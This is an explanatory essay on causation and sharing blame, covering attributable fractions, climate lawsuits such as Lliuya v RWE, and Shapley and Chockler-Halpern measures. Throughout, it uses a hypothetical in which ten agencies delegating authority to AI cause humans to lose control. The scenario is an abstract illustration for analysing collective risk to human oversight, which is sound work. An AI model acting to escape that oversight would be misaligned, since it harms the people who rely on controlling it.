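Suppose researchers follow 1,000 workers exposed to a chemical and 1,000 similar workers who are not, until everyone is 70. By then 30 of the exposed workers and 20 of the others have a certain disease. The exposed group has ten extra cases out of 30, so the attributable fraction is a third. The chemical may have caused those ten cases and had nothing to do with the other 20. Or it may have sped up the disease in everyone who got it, so that 20 people who would have fallen ill at 68 fell ill at 60. In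 that case it contributed to all 30 cases, although the count at age 70 is the same.

Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* gives these quantities separate names. The excess fraction counts only the extra cases, here a third. The etiologic fraction counts every case the exposure helped cause, which could be anything from a third of cases to all of them. Records of when people fell ill would help, but in further papers in 1989 Robins and Greenland showed that, without assumptions about how the exposure works, even ideal data generally only set limits on the true proportion.

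Losing eight years of health is a serious harm, even if bringing a harm forward can seem a technicality when a house would have burned down minutes later anyway. A court that dismisses a claim because the exposure did not double the risk may therefore turn away someone whose illness it probably hastened.

The fraction can also be too low if an exposure protects some people while harming others. If the chemical had prevented 10 of the 20 cases that would have occurred anyway and caused 20 new ones, there would again be 30 cases and a fraction of a third, but the chemical would have caused two-thirds of the cases. So in an unbiased study, a relative risk above 2 is good evidence that an exposure probably caused a typical case, but a relative risk below 2 is much weaker evidence that it did not.

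### Fractions that total 170 per cent

Attributable fractions have another peculiarity, which matters more for dividing a risk. In 1979 E. Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman compared lung cancer death rates among North American insulation workers, who had handled asbestos, with those among other men. Among men who had neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, about 11 in 100,000 died of lung cancer each year. The figure was 58 for asbestos alone, 123 for smoking alone and 602 for both.

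The death rate among men with both exposures was 602. If they had not smoked, it would have been 58, so removing smoking would have prevented 90 per cent of the deaths. If they had smoked but never handled asbestos, it would have been 123, so removing asbestos would have prevented 80 per cent, and the two fractions add up to 170 per cent.

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model in 1976 that explains how this can happen. As in the NESS test, each cause is a necessary component of a sufficient set. Rothman drew each set as a pie and its components as slices. Some lung cancers need asbestos and other, unknown components, some need smoking and other components, and some need both. The death rates can be divided accordingly:

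| What the cancer needed | Deaths per 100,000 | Prevented by removing smoking | Prevented by removing asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Asbestos but not smoking | 47 | 0 | 47 |
| Smoking but not asbestos | 112 | 112 | 0 |
| Both together | 432 | 432 | 432 |
| Total | 602 | 544 (90%) | 479 (80%) |

The 432 deaths that needed both exposures count towards both fractions, because removing either exposure would have prevented them. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) discusses a definition of synergism as the existence of such cases. The table is based on the assumptions that neither exposure ever prevents cancer and that nobody had a cancer for which either exposure alone would have been enough. If some people did, more than 432 deaths must have needed both exposures.

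A health service that can tackle only smoking or only asbestos can use the fractions to see how many lives each choice would save. But they cannot serve as shares of blame, because they add up to 170 per cent, and an insurer who charged for both would collect more than the full cost.

For the ten agencies, the fractions instead add up to too little. Removing any one delegation prevents nothing, so each agency's fraction is zero, and so is the total. If only six agencies had delegated, each fraction would have been 100 per cent and the total 600 per cent. The total is too high when the causes produce the harm only in combination, and too low when they can replace each other. Shapley shares always add up to the whole, but they don't measure what would happen if one cause were absent.

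### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind structural equations, gave the lawyer's question a precise form in 1999. The probability of necessity is the probability that someone who had both the exposure and the disease would not have had the disease without the exposure, which is the but-for test expressed as a probability. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the exposure would have given the disease to someone who had neither.

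Let *p*₁ be the risk with the exposure and *p*₀ the risk without it. Under two assumptions, both probabilities follow from these risks:

probability of necessity = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

probability of sufficiency = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

The probability of necessity equals the attributable fraction if two assumptions hold. The first is that exposed and unexposed people would have had the same risk if neither group had been exposed, and the same risk if both had, as in a randomized trial. The second is that the exposure never prevents the disease in anyone. For smoking among the insulation workers, the probability of necessity is 90 per cent, so most smokers who died of lung cancer would not have died of it without smoking. The probability of sufficiency over one year is only about half of one per cent, so smoking would have killed few of the non-smokers that year.

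Without the assumption that the exposure never protects anyone, even a perfect trial gives only a range for the probability of necessity. That probability is at least the attributable fraction, and at most (1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁ or 100 per cent, whichever is lower. In Lord Salmon's example, with risks of 52 and 90 per cent, the range is from 42 to 53 per cent, so the trial would not settle whether a shower would probably have saved a given worker. For a rare disease like Costello's, the upper limit is 100 per cent, so on the figures alone the probability could be anywhere from 15 to 100 per cent.

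A simple comparison can mislead if people were not exposed at random. Smokers, for instance, may differ from non-smokers in other ways. Jin Tian and Pearl showed in 2000 how to correct for this by combining a trial, which shows what the exposure does, with records of exposure and illness in ordinary life. Their exact formula still requires assuming that the exposure never protects anyone.

If each of the ten agencies decides by tossing a fair coin, both probabilities can be calculated. The other nine agencies' tosses have 512 possible outcomes. In 126 of them, exactly five of the nine delegate, so the first agency's decision determines whether humans lose control. In another 130, six or more delegate, and humans lose control whatever the first agency does. The risk is therefore 50 per cent if the first agency delegates and about 25 per cent if it does not. The probability of sufficiency is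 33 per cent. The probability of necessity is 49 per cent, so a claimant who had to show that the agency had more than doubled the risk would narrowly lose.

But the 49 per cent figure applies only if we know that the first agency delegated and that humans lost control, and don't know whether the other nine agencies delegated. If we learn that all ten did, we have to revise the figure to zero.

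## Climate litigation: one emitter among many

Timothy Bostic's family could name the 40 companies whose asbestos might have made him ill. Nearly everyone alive, however, has contributed to climate change, and carbon dioxide mixes so thoroughly in the air that its effect does not depend on who released it. The best-known attempt to make one emitter pay for its share concerned a single house in Peru.

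Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, co-owns a house in Huaraz, about 25 kilometres from the glacial lake Palcacocha. In 1941 the bank of debris holding back the lake gave way, and the flood killed several thousand people. According to the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), the German appeal court that decided his case, the lake held 10 to 12 million cubic metres of water a few years before that flood and 17.4 million in 2016.

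Lliuya sued the German energy company RWE in 2015. He estimated that RWE had produced 0.47 per cent of the world's industrial carbon dioxide, and asked it to pay the same percentage of the cost of making the lake safe. The law firm CMS's summary, *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*, puts the total cost at about €3.5 million, which makes RWE's share about €17,000. The court proceedings and expert reports cost about €800,000.

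By the final hearing in 2025, Lliuya's lawyers had lowered the share to 0.38 per cent, or about €13,000. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* attributes this to a fall in RWE's share of global emissions during the lawsuit. RWE's past emissions could not shrink, so its share of the historical total can only have fallen because others had emitted more. Under a proportional rule, a company therefore owes less for the same emissions when others emit more, unless the total cost also rises.

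As an alternative, Lliuya asked that RWE remove its share of the water, which came to 81,780 cubic metres. Both sides agreed that removing it would not end the danger. RWE said the pipes already at the lake could drain 108,000 cubic metres a day, more than its entire share. Paying a share of the cost is more useful than removing a share of the water, but only if somebody pays for the rest of the work.

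### Would the danger have been the same?

The regional court in Essen dismissed the claim in December 2016. It rejected most of Lliuya's requests as too vague, partly because he had left the court to estimate RWE's share. According to Oberlandesgericht Hamm's press release *OLG Hamm verhandelt Zivilrechtsstreit des peruanischen Landwirts gegen RWE* (2017), the Essen judges considered causation only for the smallest request, €6,384 for work on his house. They reasoned that there would still be a danger of flooding without RWE's emissions. They added that everyone's emissions had mixed indistinguishably, and that even a large emitter did not significantly increase the effects of climate change.

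The appeal court in Hamm disagreed and sent the case to the evidence stage in 2017. In its final judgment of 28 May 2025, it applied the but-for test to the danger "in its concrete form". On Lliuya's account, every fraction of a degree of warming melts more ice and adds water to the lake. Without RWE's emissions, the danger would have been more than trivially smaller, so those emissions were a necessary but not sufficient condition of the danger as it actually was.

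Both courts used the but-for test, but the Essen judges asked whether there would still be a danger without the defendant's emissions, while the Hamm judges asked whether the danger would be as great. The Hamm court's more detailed description of the outcome is legitimate here, since a homeowner has good reason to care whether a flood becomes more likely.

Suing before any flood helped Lliuya, because a danger can grow by small amounts, while a flood either reaches a house or does not. If the lake had already burst, he would have had to show that without RWE's emissions the water would have missed his house or done less damage. The loss of control is also all or nothing, so the Hamm approach would not make any of the ten agencies a cause of it.

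The claim also needed a rule for dividing the cost. Even if RWE made the danger slightly greater, that alone would not show that it should pay 0.38 per cent of the cost of removing the danger entirely. A proportional rule is only one possibility when the climate does not respond linearly to emissions.

RWE relied on a 1987 decision in which Germany's highest civil court refused compensation to a forest owner whose trees were damaged by air pollution. The wind determined whose pollution fell on which trees, and nobody could trace it. The Hamm court replied that nobody needs to trace carbon dioxide, because it mixes in the atmosphere and warms the whole planet whatever path it takes. If all emissions feed one process, every large producer contributes to it and only the amounts are in doubt. Lord Reid reasoned similarly about the two sources of dust in the foundry worker's lungs.

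### RWE compared with other emitters

German law also requires adequate causation, which excludes freak chains of events and acts that did not appreciably increase the risk. It depends on what an ideally well-informed observer in the defendant's position could have foreseen when the defendant acted. The Hamm court thought a large energy company could have foreseen the effects of its emissions by the mid-1960s. The chemist Charles Keeling had been measuring the rise in carbon dioxide since 1958, and a 1965 report to the American president had described the likely warming. Even if the right date were 1992, as RWE argued, the company could still be liable for what it emitted afterwards.

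RWE also argued that its share was too small to matter. The court replied that a contribution should be judged by its size relative to the others, rather than by the percentage itself. RWE's 0.38 per cent of industrial emissions was about 0.24 per cent of all carbon dioxide emissions. But no company in the study that Lliuya relied on had produced more than 3.6 per cent, and RWE ranked 23rd of 81, with more than a tenth of the largest emitter's total. The court also cited an older German case in which a vaccination counted as an adequate cause of a death, although the chance of such a death was less than 0.01 per cent.

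The judges answered the objection that everyone could then sue everyone else by comparing RWE's emissions with an individual's. An average German is responsible for 10.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while RWE emitted 164 million tonnes in 2013, about 16 million times as much. The judges thought this difference was large enough to rule out suits against ordinary people.

A test that compares contributors with each other cannot excuse all of a thousand equal offices, as a minimum percentage can. But its result depends on who counts as one contributor. The court added together the emissions from power stations run by RWE's subsidiaries because RWE controlled those subsidiaries. If 50 independent companies had owned the same power stations, each would have produced less than 0.01 per cent of industrial emissions and might have escaped liability, although the glacier would have melted just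 as much.

None of these remarks binds another court. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) calls them *obiter dicta*, comments not needed for the decision, since Lliuya lost on another ground. They also rest on his version of the facts, which the judges assumed to be true to decide whether the claim was worth investigating. RWE denied that its share was 0.38 per cent. It also suggested that El Niño and local soot had helped to melt the ice, and that the authorities had let the lake stay high because people needed drinking water. The court took evidence only on the final link, the risk to the house, and never found that RWE's emissions had melted any of the glacier.

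Other German appeal courts may not follow Hamm. According to Ashurst's *Greenwatch*, those in Munich and Stuttgart have rejected climate claims against carmakers, holding that climate protection is a matter for the legislature. But those claimants relied on personal rights rather than property. In Switzerland, four people from the Indonesian island of Pari have sued the cement company Holcim over its 0.42 per cent share of emissions.

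### A one per cent chance of a flood

Lliuya lost because the court did not believe that his house was in enough danger. It took 30 years as the longest relevant period. Its experts calculated that water would reach the house only if a fall of ice or rock sent a wave at least 20 metres high across the lake, and they expected such a wave about once in 3,000 years. If an event happens on average once in *T* years, the chance of at least one in *n* years is:

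1 − (1 − 1/*T*)^*n*

For *T* = 3,000 and *n* = 30, this is 1 per cent. Even then, the experts expected water only about 20 centimetres deep, which would not threaten the building.

Lliuya's side had put the danger much higher. Wilfried Haeberli, a retired professor from Zurich, estimated a roughly 30 per cent chance that more than a million cubic metres of rock or ice would fall somewhere around the lake within 30 years. He took the frequency of such falls in the Alps and adjusted it for the area of steep, frozen ground at Palcacocha. The court's experts objected that he had not examined the rock above this lake. With what they considered the correct data, his method gave 5.6 per cent, and most such falls would not flood the house. Lliuya's own experts had suggested that a danger should count only if its chance was at least about 10 per cent over 30 years, equivalent to one event in 300 years.

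The judges therefore used two different standards for small numbers. RWE's 0.38 per cent was large enough because other emitters' shares were small too, but a 1 per cent danger was too small in absolute terms. This is defensible because the first percentage measures one emitter's share of the danger, while the second measures the danger itself. If RWE's part of the danger matched its share of emissions, removing those emissions would have reduced the chance of a flood from 1 per cent to 0.9962 per cent. An office considering a single delegation to AI could face a similar calculation, with an even less certain total risk.

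Lliuya cited a German case about an exploding lemonade bottle, in which a chance below 0.1 per cent had been enough for liability. The Hamm court replied that a manufacturer keeps producing bottles, so a tiny risk adds up over time, whereas Lliuya's claim concerned a single relationship between two parties. That reply is fair for one house, but Huaraz has about 50,000 inhabitants, and a flood would strike many of them at once. A claim by one owner leaves out most of that loss, which a government deciding whether to drain the lake would have to include.

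### Removing one producer from the climate record

The Hamm court did not have to decide whether scientists could trace a loss to one company. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) argues that they can. It estimates the economic damage from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020 due to each of 111 fossil fuel producers, counting both the producers' own emissions and those of customers who burned their fuel.

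Their counterfactual is a world in which one producer's emissions never happened and everything else stayed the same. They ran a simple climate model more than a thousand times with all emissions, then again without the producer's, and took the difference in global temperature. They used 80 simulations with larger models to work out how global warming changes the five hottest days of the year in each region. They then used past statistics on heat and economic growth to convert the hotter days into lost income. Tropical regions lose more than one percentage point of growth for each extra degree on those days, while temperate regions lose much less. They assumed that economies recover from a heatwave after two or three years, which makes the estimates lower than if they had assumed permanent losses.

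By this method, Chevron is responsible for about 0.025 °C of the more than 1 °C of warming by 2020, and for between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses. The central estimate is $2.05 trillion for Saudi Aramco and $28 trillion for all 111 producers together (range $12 trillion to $49 trillion). Even the lowest figures are large, but the width of the ranges matters more to a court that has to name a sum, since the top of Chevron's range is more than four times the bottom.

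Callahan and Mankin chose this design because it corresponds to the but-for test, which they expect courts to prefer to proportional shares. The design works because heat damage is a graded harm, so removing one producer reduces the damage a little even though the others remain. The same calculation for one of the ten agencies would show zero effect.

Callahan and Mankin's most questionable assumption is that the rest of the global oil trade would have been the same without Chevron. If Chevron had never sold any oil, other companies would surely have made some of those sales instead. The study's figure therefore measures the harm caused by emissions from Chevron's products, not the harm the world would have avoided if Chevron had not existed, which could be much smaller. A court deciding who should pay probably wants to know the first, but the second matters more to a government deciding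 whether to stop a company from drilling.

Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, studied individual heatwaves rather than financial losses. Of the 226 heatwaves that an international disaster database recorded between 2000 and 2023, they kept the 213 that passed their statistical tests. Only nine of the original 226 were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, because heatwaves there are poorly reported. They found that in the climate of 1850–1900, the typical heatwave of 2000–2009 would have been about 20 times less likely, and the typical heatwave of 2010–2019 about 200 times less likely.

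Quilcaille and colleagues divided warming's effect on heatwaves among 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement by simulating, for each producer, a world in which it had never emitted. Together, the 180 accounted for 0.67 °C of the 1.30 °C of global warming by 2023, and the 14 largest accounted for half of that 0.67 °C. The researchers then used the relationship between global temperature and each heatwave to calculate how much each producer had increased the heatwave's temperature and probability. No producer had made any heatwave more than 0.18 °C hotter.

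The effects look much larger when measured by probability. Emissions from the former Soviet Union, the largest producer, made 53 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than in 1850–1900, and emissions from Elgaugol, the smallest, did the same for 16. Quilcaille and colleagues conclude that each producer's emissions alone were enough to make possible some heatwaves that had been virtually impossible before.

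A producer with a ratio of 10,000 may still have made little difference to the present risk. Suppose a heatwave had a one in a billion chance of happening in any year before industrialization and now has a 5 per cent chance. A producer responsible for one five-thousandth of the increase has added 0.001 percentage points. That is 10,000 times the original chance, but without this producer the present chance would still be 4.999 per cent. As with the doubled risks in the Texas asbestos case, how much the ratio matters depends on the baseline. The comparison with 1850–1900 is useful for showing that humans made a heatwave possible, but it is a poor measure of how much stopping one producer would have helped.

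Both studies attribute emissions from burning fuel to the company that produced the fuel, whereas RWE was sued over power stations that burned coal. If courts charged mining companies for the emissions from their coal and power companies for burning it, they could charge twice for the same tonne of carbon dioxide. Quilcaille and colleagues call their allocation a modelling choice, and it does not settle who should pay.

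### Governments that call their emissions small

Governments also argue that their emissions are too small to matter. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), several states challenged the US Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency replied that any reduction would be slight and that growth in countries such as China and India would outweigh it. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. It reasoned that governments rarely solve large problems in a single step, and that lower American emissions would slow the global increase whatever other countries did.

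The agency's argument about China and India was weak because their growth did not depend on American rules for cars. If their emissions were going to rise anyway, a reduction in the United States would still leave the world with less carbon dioxide than it would otherwise have. The argument would be stronger if Americans' lower petrol use reduced the price and led people elsewhere to burn more, because the extra emissions would replace at least some of those the Americans had avoided.

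The majority also noted that American transport produced over 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, more than almost any whole country. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought the Court should consider only the emissions from new cars that a rule would prevent, and he did not believe that Massachusetts could connect such a small part of the total with the loss of its coast. Roberts was right that the effect of a decision depends on what it would change. But if a government may ignore every measure that is small compared with the whole problem, it can avoid ever having to act by dividing its policies into small enough steps.

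In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women argued that their country was doing too little to protect them from heat. The European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had not set a national limit on its remaining emissions. The judges declined to apply the but-for test and held it sufficient that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. However, they rejected the claims of four individual women because none had shown that climate change affected her severely enough. As in Lliuya's case, proving a serious danger to one person was a greater obstacle than the small size of the defendant's contribution.

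When a harm grows gradually, a real prospect of reducing it is a much easier test to meet than necessity. One agency's restraint has no real prospect of reducing the harm if the other nine are certain to delegate, but a government that could have stopped five of them might meet the test.

In an advisory opinion of July 2025, which is not formally binding, the International Court of Justice concluded that a state can breach its climate obligations even if no one proves that the breach caused a particular harm. A claim for compensation by another state, however, requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and the injury. A court would have to consider whether climate change caused the harmful event, and then how much of the damage can be attributed to a particular state or group of states. The judges thought the link harder to establish than for local pollution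 but not impossible, and left it to be decided case by case.

### Approving one coal mine

A planning authority must decide on a project before the harm occurs and without knowing what other authorities will approve. In 2022, the Independent Planning Commission of New South Wales allowed MACH Energy to extend the Mount Pleasant open-cut coal mine for 22 years. According to the litigation database Climate Case Chart, about 98 per cent of the project's predicted emissions would come from other people's use of the coal. A local environmental group challenged the approval in court.

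The group lost at first but won in the state's Court of Appeal in July 2025. Planning law required the commission to consider the mine's likely impacts, including those in the locality. The judges held that the commission had considered the mine's emissions but not how climate change would affect the surrounding region while the mine was operating, and they declared the approval invalid.

The region will certainly get hotter even without this mine, and the mine's own emissions would change the region's temperature by a minute amount. One could therefore doubt whether the region's warming was an impact of the mine. The High Court of Australia's page for *MACH Energy Australia Pty Ltd v. Denman Aberdeen Muswellbrook Scone Healthy Environment* lists among the issues whether a lower court should examine the causal connection between the project and the local impact.

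In its judgment of 7 October 2026, the High Court left open whether climate change could be an environmental impact in the mine's locality, because all the judges agreed that the commission had done what the general rule on impacts required. But a majority found that the commission had failed in a different duty to consider conditions that would keep the project's greenhouse gas emissions as low as practicable. For emissions by the coal's eventual users, the commission had only asked whether national policies and international agreements such as the Paris Agreement dealt with them.

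Merner (2026), in *Two High Courts Grapple With Climate Accountability*, reports a three-to-two judgment upholding the invalidation of the approval. Merner works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which intervened in the case. According to Climate Case Chart's more cautious account, the case has gone back to a lower court to decide whether the approval can be corrected or is wholly or partly invalid.

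The commission breached a duty to consider whether it could reduce the mine's emissions, and that duty applied whatever the mine's share of global warming. A similar rule could require an agency to look for ways to limit a transfer of authority to an AI system, or to keep it reversible, before anyone had calculated the agency's share of the risk. The agency could then not leave the matter to national policy without considering its own decision. But the rule would not determine how much efficiency the agency should give up for a given reduction in risk, and an agency that had properly considered stricter conditions could still reject them.

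### Suncor and the question of state law

The next major American ruling will probably contain little about causation. In *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, local governments in Colorado want oil companies to help pay for adapting to wildfires, floods and heatwaves. The U.S. Supreme Court heard argument on 5 October 2026, and a decision is likely by the summer of 2027. The main issue is preemption, or whether federal law bars these claims under state law. Some justices also asked whether the Court should wait until the state courts had finished with the case.

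Law360's *Justices Fret Any Climate Tort Ruling Will Open Pandora's Box* reports that the justices worried about almost limitless litigation but found it hard to distinguish climate claims from those over tobacco and opioids. The local governments could lose on preemption without any court deciding whether the companies' conduct caused their costs. They will still have to prove causation if they win on preemption.

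That proof may be harder than the attribution studies suggest. As Merner emphasizes, the local governments accuse the companies of misleading the public about the dangers of their products. Under the usual but-for test, a court would compare what happened with what would have happened if the companies had told the truth, and people would still have bought a great deal of oil. Callahan and Mankin's calculation removes all of a company's emissions, which suits a claim like Lliuya's because the German rule he relied on does not require unlawful conduct. In a deception claim, only the extra emissions the deception caused would count, and estimating them requires evidence about how consumers and governments would have behaved as well as about the climate.

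## Dividing a joint harm into shares

Lliuya wanted RWE's payment to match its share of emissions. Other rules are possible, and for a threshold harm they can give very different results. Suppose a paper mill releases 5 units of waste into a lake, a tannery releases 3 and a dairy releases 2, all at the same moment. Six units are enough to kill the fish, and the fish die.

The mill was a but-for cause, since the other two released only 5 units between them, too few to kill the fish. The tannery and the dairy were not but-for causes, because removing either one alone would not have saved the fish. Both still pass the NESS test, because either one's release was enough to bring the mill's up to a fatal dose. The test therefore counts all three as causes, but it does not determine how much of the harm to assign to each.

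### Does causation come in degrees?

If causation comes in degrees, there may be a fact about how much each factory contributed. Braham and van Hees argue in *Degrees of Causation* (2009) that it does, although they concede that size alone does not make something more of a cause. In their example, a committee's five members have votes weighted 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. If only the members with 35 and 20 vote for it, it passes, and neither vote was more of a cause than the other, since neither was enough by itself.

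But an act can be necessary to several sufficient sets, and Braham and van Hees count those sets for each act. The mill's waste was necessary to three sets, which were the mill with the tannery, the mill with the dairy, and all three factories together. The tannery's waste was necessary only to its set with the mill, and the dairy's only to its own set with the mill. Dividing each count by the total of five gives shares of 60, 20 and 20 per cent.

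A stricter count would leave out the set of all three factories, because it includes one more factory than is needed, and the shares would be 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Braham and van Hees reject the stricter count because of its result for another committee, where one powerful member can pass a motion alone and any three of the other four can also pass it. If all five vote in favour, the stricter count gives the powerful member 1/13 of the causation and each of the others 3/13. Their own count gives more plausible shares of 11/23 and 3/23. Still, the mill's three sets are overlapping descriptions of the same ten units of waste, and it is not obvious that belonging to more sets means doing more to kill the fish.

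The philosopher Alex Kaiserman, by contrast, thinks that being a cause is all or nothing, but that some causes contribute more than others. Similarly, when several people surround a tree, nobody surrounds it more than anyone else, but one person may contribute more to surrounding it. Kaiserman measures a cause's contribution by how close it came to being sufficient for the effect. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) describes this view before criticizing it.

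It is not obvious why a cause's share should depend on sufficiency rather than necessity. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio imagines a cook who makes a dish with black beans and cilantro. The beans are the larger ingredient, but any other beans would have done, whereas no other herb could have replaced the cilantro. Sartorio thinks there is no answer to which contributed more overall, and concludes that causation only appears to come in degrees. Some writers on the ethics of war hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to the fighting. On Sartorio's view, these writers need a different argument.

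Baron and colleagues add that nobody needs degrees of causation. If all of one company's waste reaches a lake and most of another's evaporates, the first company caused more pollution, and a court can say so without calling that company more of a cause. They also imagine two directors who bankrupt a company, one by losing a million dollars through mild carelessness and the other by losing a hundred thousand through gross negligence. A court can consider the sums and the negligence directly, and it would learn nothing more from a figure for each director's "amount of causation".

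They also argue that no formula could combine the various measures into one overall ranking. They rely on a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, which shows that no method of turning voters' rankings into a single ranking can meet a short list of plausible conditions. If measures of causation are like voters, no method of combining them can meet those conditions either. But the theorem applies to rankings, and philosophers usually express closeness to necessity or sufficiency as a probability, so one could average the two probabilities. It would be difficult, though, to justify giving them equal weight, or any other weights.

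One of the weaker objections to degrees of causation is that something either is a cause or is not. Demirtas (2022) points out in *Causation comes in degrees* that a belief either is or is not justified, yet some beliefs are better justified than others.

Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply to the sceptics that degrees of causation can be useful even if there is no single correct measure. A well-known map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors, and just listing them does not help anyone choose a policy. In experiments about businesses that dump waste, some participants were completely confident that a business was a weak cause. Illari and colleagues use this result to answer Baron and colleagues, who had suggested that people who call something a partial cause may only be unsure whether it was a cause at all.

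Experiments in which people rate causes are good evidence about how people think, but they offer little help with dividing a harm into shares. When winning a prize takes both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six, the less probable event, as the stronger cause. When either of two events would have been enough, they rate the more probable one higher. Illari and colleagues themselves agree that degrees of causation cannot set degrees of moral responsibility. Both sides therefore accept that there are several graded measures, and neither offers one that a court would have to use.

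### Four rules for the same lake

The proportional rule divides the harm by quantity, so the mill's share is 50 per cent, the tannery's 30 and the dairy's 20. The removal rule measures how much of the harm would disappear if one contributor alone were removed. The fish would have lived without the mill, but removing only the tannery or only the dairy would not have saved them, so the mill's figure is 100 per cent and the others' are zero.

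Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how far an act was from being decisive. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the act, then:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

An act that was not a cause has a degree of zero. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote mattered, so the degree is 1/6. In the lake example, the mill's degree is 1. The tannery would be decisive after one change, the dairy releasing nothing, so its degree is 1/2. The dairy's degree is also 1/2. In the ten-agency example, four other agencies would have to refrain before one agency's decision mattered, so each has a degree of 1/5.

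These degrees add up to 2 in both cases, so they cannot serve directly as shares of a bill. Chockler and Halpern remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also suggest giving larger contributors more weight, which would change the tannery's degree to 3/5 and the dairy's to 2/5. But weighting does not always distinguish large contributors from small ones. In their own example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They put each person's degree at 1/2 without weights, which looks like a slip. Both loads were necessary, so by their definition each degree is 1, with or without weights.

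In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) admits that the definition is naive and suggests that 1/2^*k* might sometimes fit people's intuitions better. Each agency's degree would then be 1/16 instead of 1/5. The ten-agency example gives no reason to prefer either formula.

The Shapley share comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves together. One lists every order in which the contributors could arrive, notes how much each adds to the harm on arrival, and takes the average. If *v*(*S*) is the harm that a group *S* would cause without the others, and there are *n* contributors, then:

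share of *i* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every group *S* that does not include *i*. The three factories can arrive in six orders. In the two orders that start with the mill, the second factory takes the total past six units. That factory is the tannery in one order and the dairy in the other. In the remaining four orders, the mill takes the total past six. The mill's share is therefore 2/3, and the tannery and the dairy have 1/6 each. Among the ten agencies, the sixth to arrive completes the loss of control, and each agency is sixth in a tenth of the orders.

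Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- The shares add up to the whole.
- Contributors who would add the same amount to any group have equal shares.
- A contributor who never adds anything has no share.
- If two situations are combined, each contributor's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

Braham and van Hees doubt the last condition, because combining two situations can create new causal relations. Their objection is strong if, say, two pollutants react with each other. It is weaker if the two harms are independent and a court is only adding up the damages.

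| Rule | Mill (5) | Tannery (3) | Dairy (2) | Total | Each of ten agencies | Total for the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to quantity | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Removal of one contributor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/5 | 2 |
| Shapley share | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/10 | 1 |

### What the rules assume

The proportional rule counts every unit equally wherever the threshold is, but the Shapley share depends on the threshold. If it took 8 units to kill the fish, the mill and the tannery would both be necessary and the dairy's waste would never matter, so the mill and the tannery would each have a half and the dairy nothing. If it took all 10 units, each factory would have a third, although the mill released two and a half times as much as the dairy.

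The two rules agree when the threshold is unknown and equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. Whatever the order of arrival, the mill's waste then has a 50 per cent chance of bringing the total to the threshold, the tannery's 30 per cent and the dairy's 20 per cent. These percentages are therefore their average Shapley shares. This is probably the best argument for dividing a threshold harm by quantity, but it fails if some thresholds are more likely than others.

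Removal assumes that the other contributors would have carried on as before. The shares it gives may not add up to 100 per cent, as with the attributable fractions for smoking and asbestos. The degree of responsibility assumes that every change is equally easy to imagine, whether at a treasury or a fishing-licence office. The Shapley share treats every order as equally likely, even when the actual order is known. If the ten agencies delegated one after another, the last four added nothing to the loss of control, but a calculation that ignores the dates still gives each of them a tenth.

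Much of this disagreement disappears when a harm comes in degrees and grows evenly. For each of the ten farms pumping from one aquifer, the proportional rule, removal and the Shapley share all give a tenth. That tenth is a finding, because the harm would have been a tenth smaller without that farm.

Each agency comes sixth in a tenth of the possible orders, and four others would have had to refrain before its decision mattered. Neither fact establishes that a tenth of the loss of control belongs to that agency. That conclusion also requires deciding that the shares should total 100 per cent and that equal contributors should have equal shares. These conventions are reasonable for dividing a bill, but they do not imply that stopping one agency would have prevented a tenth of the loss.

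Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes into account what the person knew before acting. It is the person's average degree of responsibility over the situations they considered possible. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

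If one agency delegates and the other nine each decide by a fair coin toss, its degree of blame for the loss of control is about 36 per cent, but its decision raises the probability of the loss by only about 25 percentage points. The blame is higher because it also counts cases in which seven or more agencies delegate and the loss would have happened without this agency. A risk analyst who used the degree of blame as an estimate of added risk would overstate the effect of the decision.

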